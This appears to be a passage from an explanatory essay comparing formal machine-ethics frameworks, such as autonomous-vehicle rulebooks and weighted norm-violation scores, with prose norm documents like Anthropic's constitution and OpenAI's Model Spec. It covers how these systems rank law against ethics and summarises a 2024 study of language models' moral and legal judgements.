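This is the closest any of these systems comes to a test of law against ethics. Fault is largely a legal matter, and impact speed is a rough guide to how badly people will get hurt. The test confirms that the car follows whichever ranking it is given, but it can't show which ranking is right. Ranking fault first protects the manufacturer from paying damages, but it could mean worse injuries for the people in both vehicles. There is also a moral argument for it, since the people in the opposite lane have done nothing wrong. The rulebook doesn't record which of these reasons the designers had.

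Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from regulations that follow an informed public debate, not from engineers. Their production code had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. They estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups.

Rulebooks support the single-procedure claim more than the shared-logic claim, because they have no operator for obligation and derive no duties. An engineer could define one rule in deontic logic and another with a formula from physics, since the procedure compares only the resulting scores.

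Batzorig and colleagues propose adding up violations instead of ranking them. Each norm, whether it concerns safety, fairness, privacy or regulatory compliance, has a score φᵢ that is negative when the machine breaks it, and a weight αᵢ. The total is:

Ψ = Σ αᵢ · max(0, −φᵢ)

The machine then makes the smallest change to its planned action that lowers this total enough. Because the total is a sum, a serious breach of the law can be acceptable if it prevents enough minor breaches of privacy. A ranking with law on top would never allow this. Batzorig and colleagues give only illustrative results, so it is hard to say how the method would behave with real statutes.

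Here is how the formal systems compare:

| System | Source of its norms | One engine for law and ethics? | Tested where they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Laws of war and rules of engagement | It has no ethical norms beyond these | It has nothing for the law to conflict with |
| Normative supervisor, both versions | Invented game rules | Yes in principle, by swapping or adding norms | No |
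| Learned penalties (2026) | Invented game rules | Yes in principle | Only with conflicting game rules |
| Rulebooks | Traffic law, safety, liability and local custom | Yes, but not one logic of obligation | In staged planning tests, such as fault against impact speed |

Neither the gun simulations by Bringsjord's group nor LogiKEy's separate legal and ethical case studies tested a conflict between law and morality.

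### Norms written in prose

Large language models, the most widely used AI systems, don't work from formal rules. Their developers write norms in ordinary language and use them in training. Examples are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Neither document is a formal framework, because neither has a fixed notation or rules of inference, and nobody can prove from the text what a model will do.

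OpenAI and Anthropic treat law differently. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec require the assistant to comply with applicable laws. They separately rule out helping with grave harms such as persecution, and they instruct the model not to make itself an enforcer of law or morality. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 gives legal compliance no rank of its own. It generally puts safety, meaning not undermining human oversight of AI, above ethics, and treats the rule of law as one of many values to weigh. Anthropic also wants the model's conscience to act as a safeguard in case the law permits something terrible.

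OpenAI's approach is closer to law as a floor, with an exception for grave wrongs, and Anthropic's is closer to weighing. Both would probably lead to the same result in the innkeeper case, since both give a model grounds for refusing to report a guest for his religion. OpenAI's rule about enforcement also suggests that the smart home that detects a teenager's cannabis shouldn't call the police on its own initiative. But these are interpretations of prose, and if another reader reasonably weighed the same passages differently, a theorem prover couldn't settle the disagreement.

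Developers have to test what models do. *Exploring the Psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida and colleagues, 2024), an early study, repeated eight psychology experiments with four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Agreement with human answers varied between experiments, and GPT-4 came closest overall. Even where the models' answers correlated strongly with people's, the models tended to show larger effects than people did, partly because their answers varied less.

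Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The study also compared the models' judgements with people's and did not observe how models act, such as whether one would send the police a guest's name. Newer models are still worth testing for the same lack of variation. People were divided over whether a grossly unjust statute is truly law, and users who all got the same confident answer from a model would not see that disagreement.
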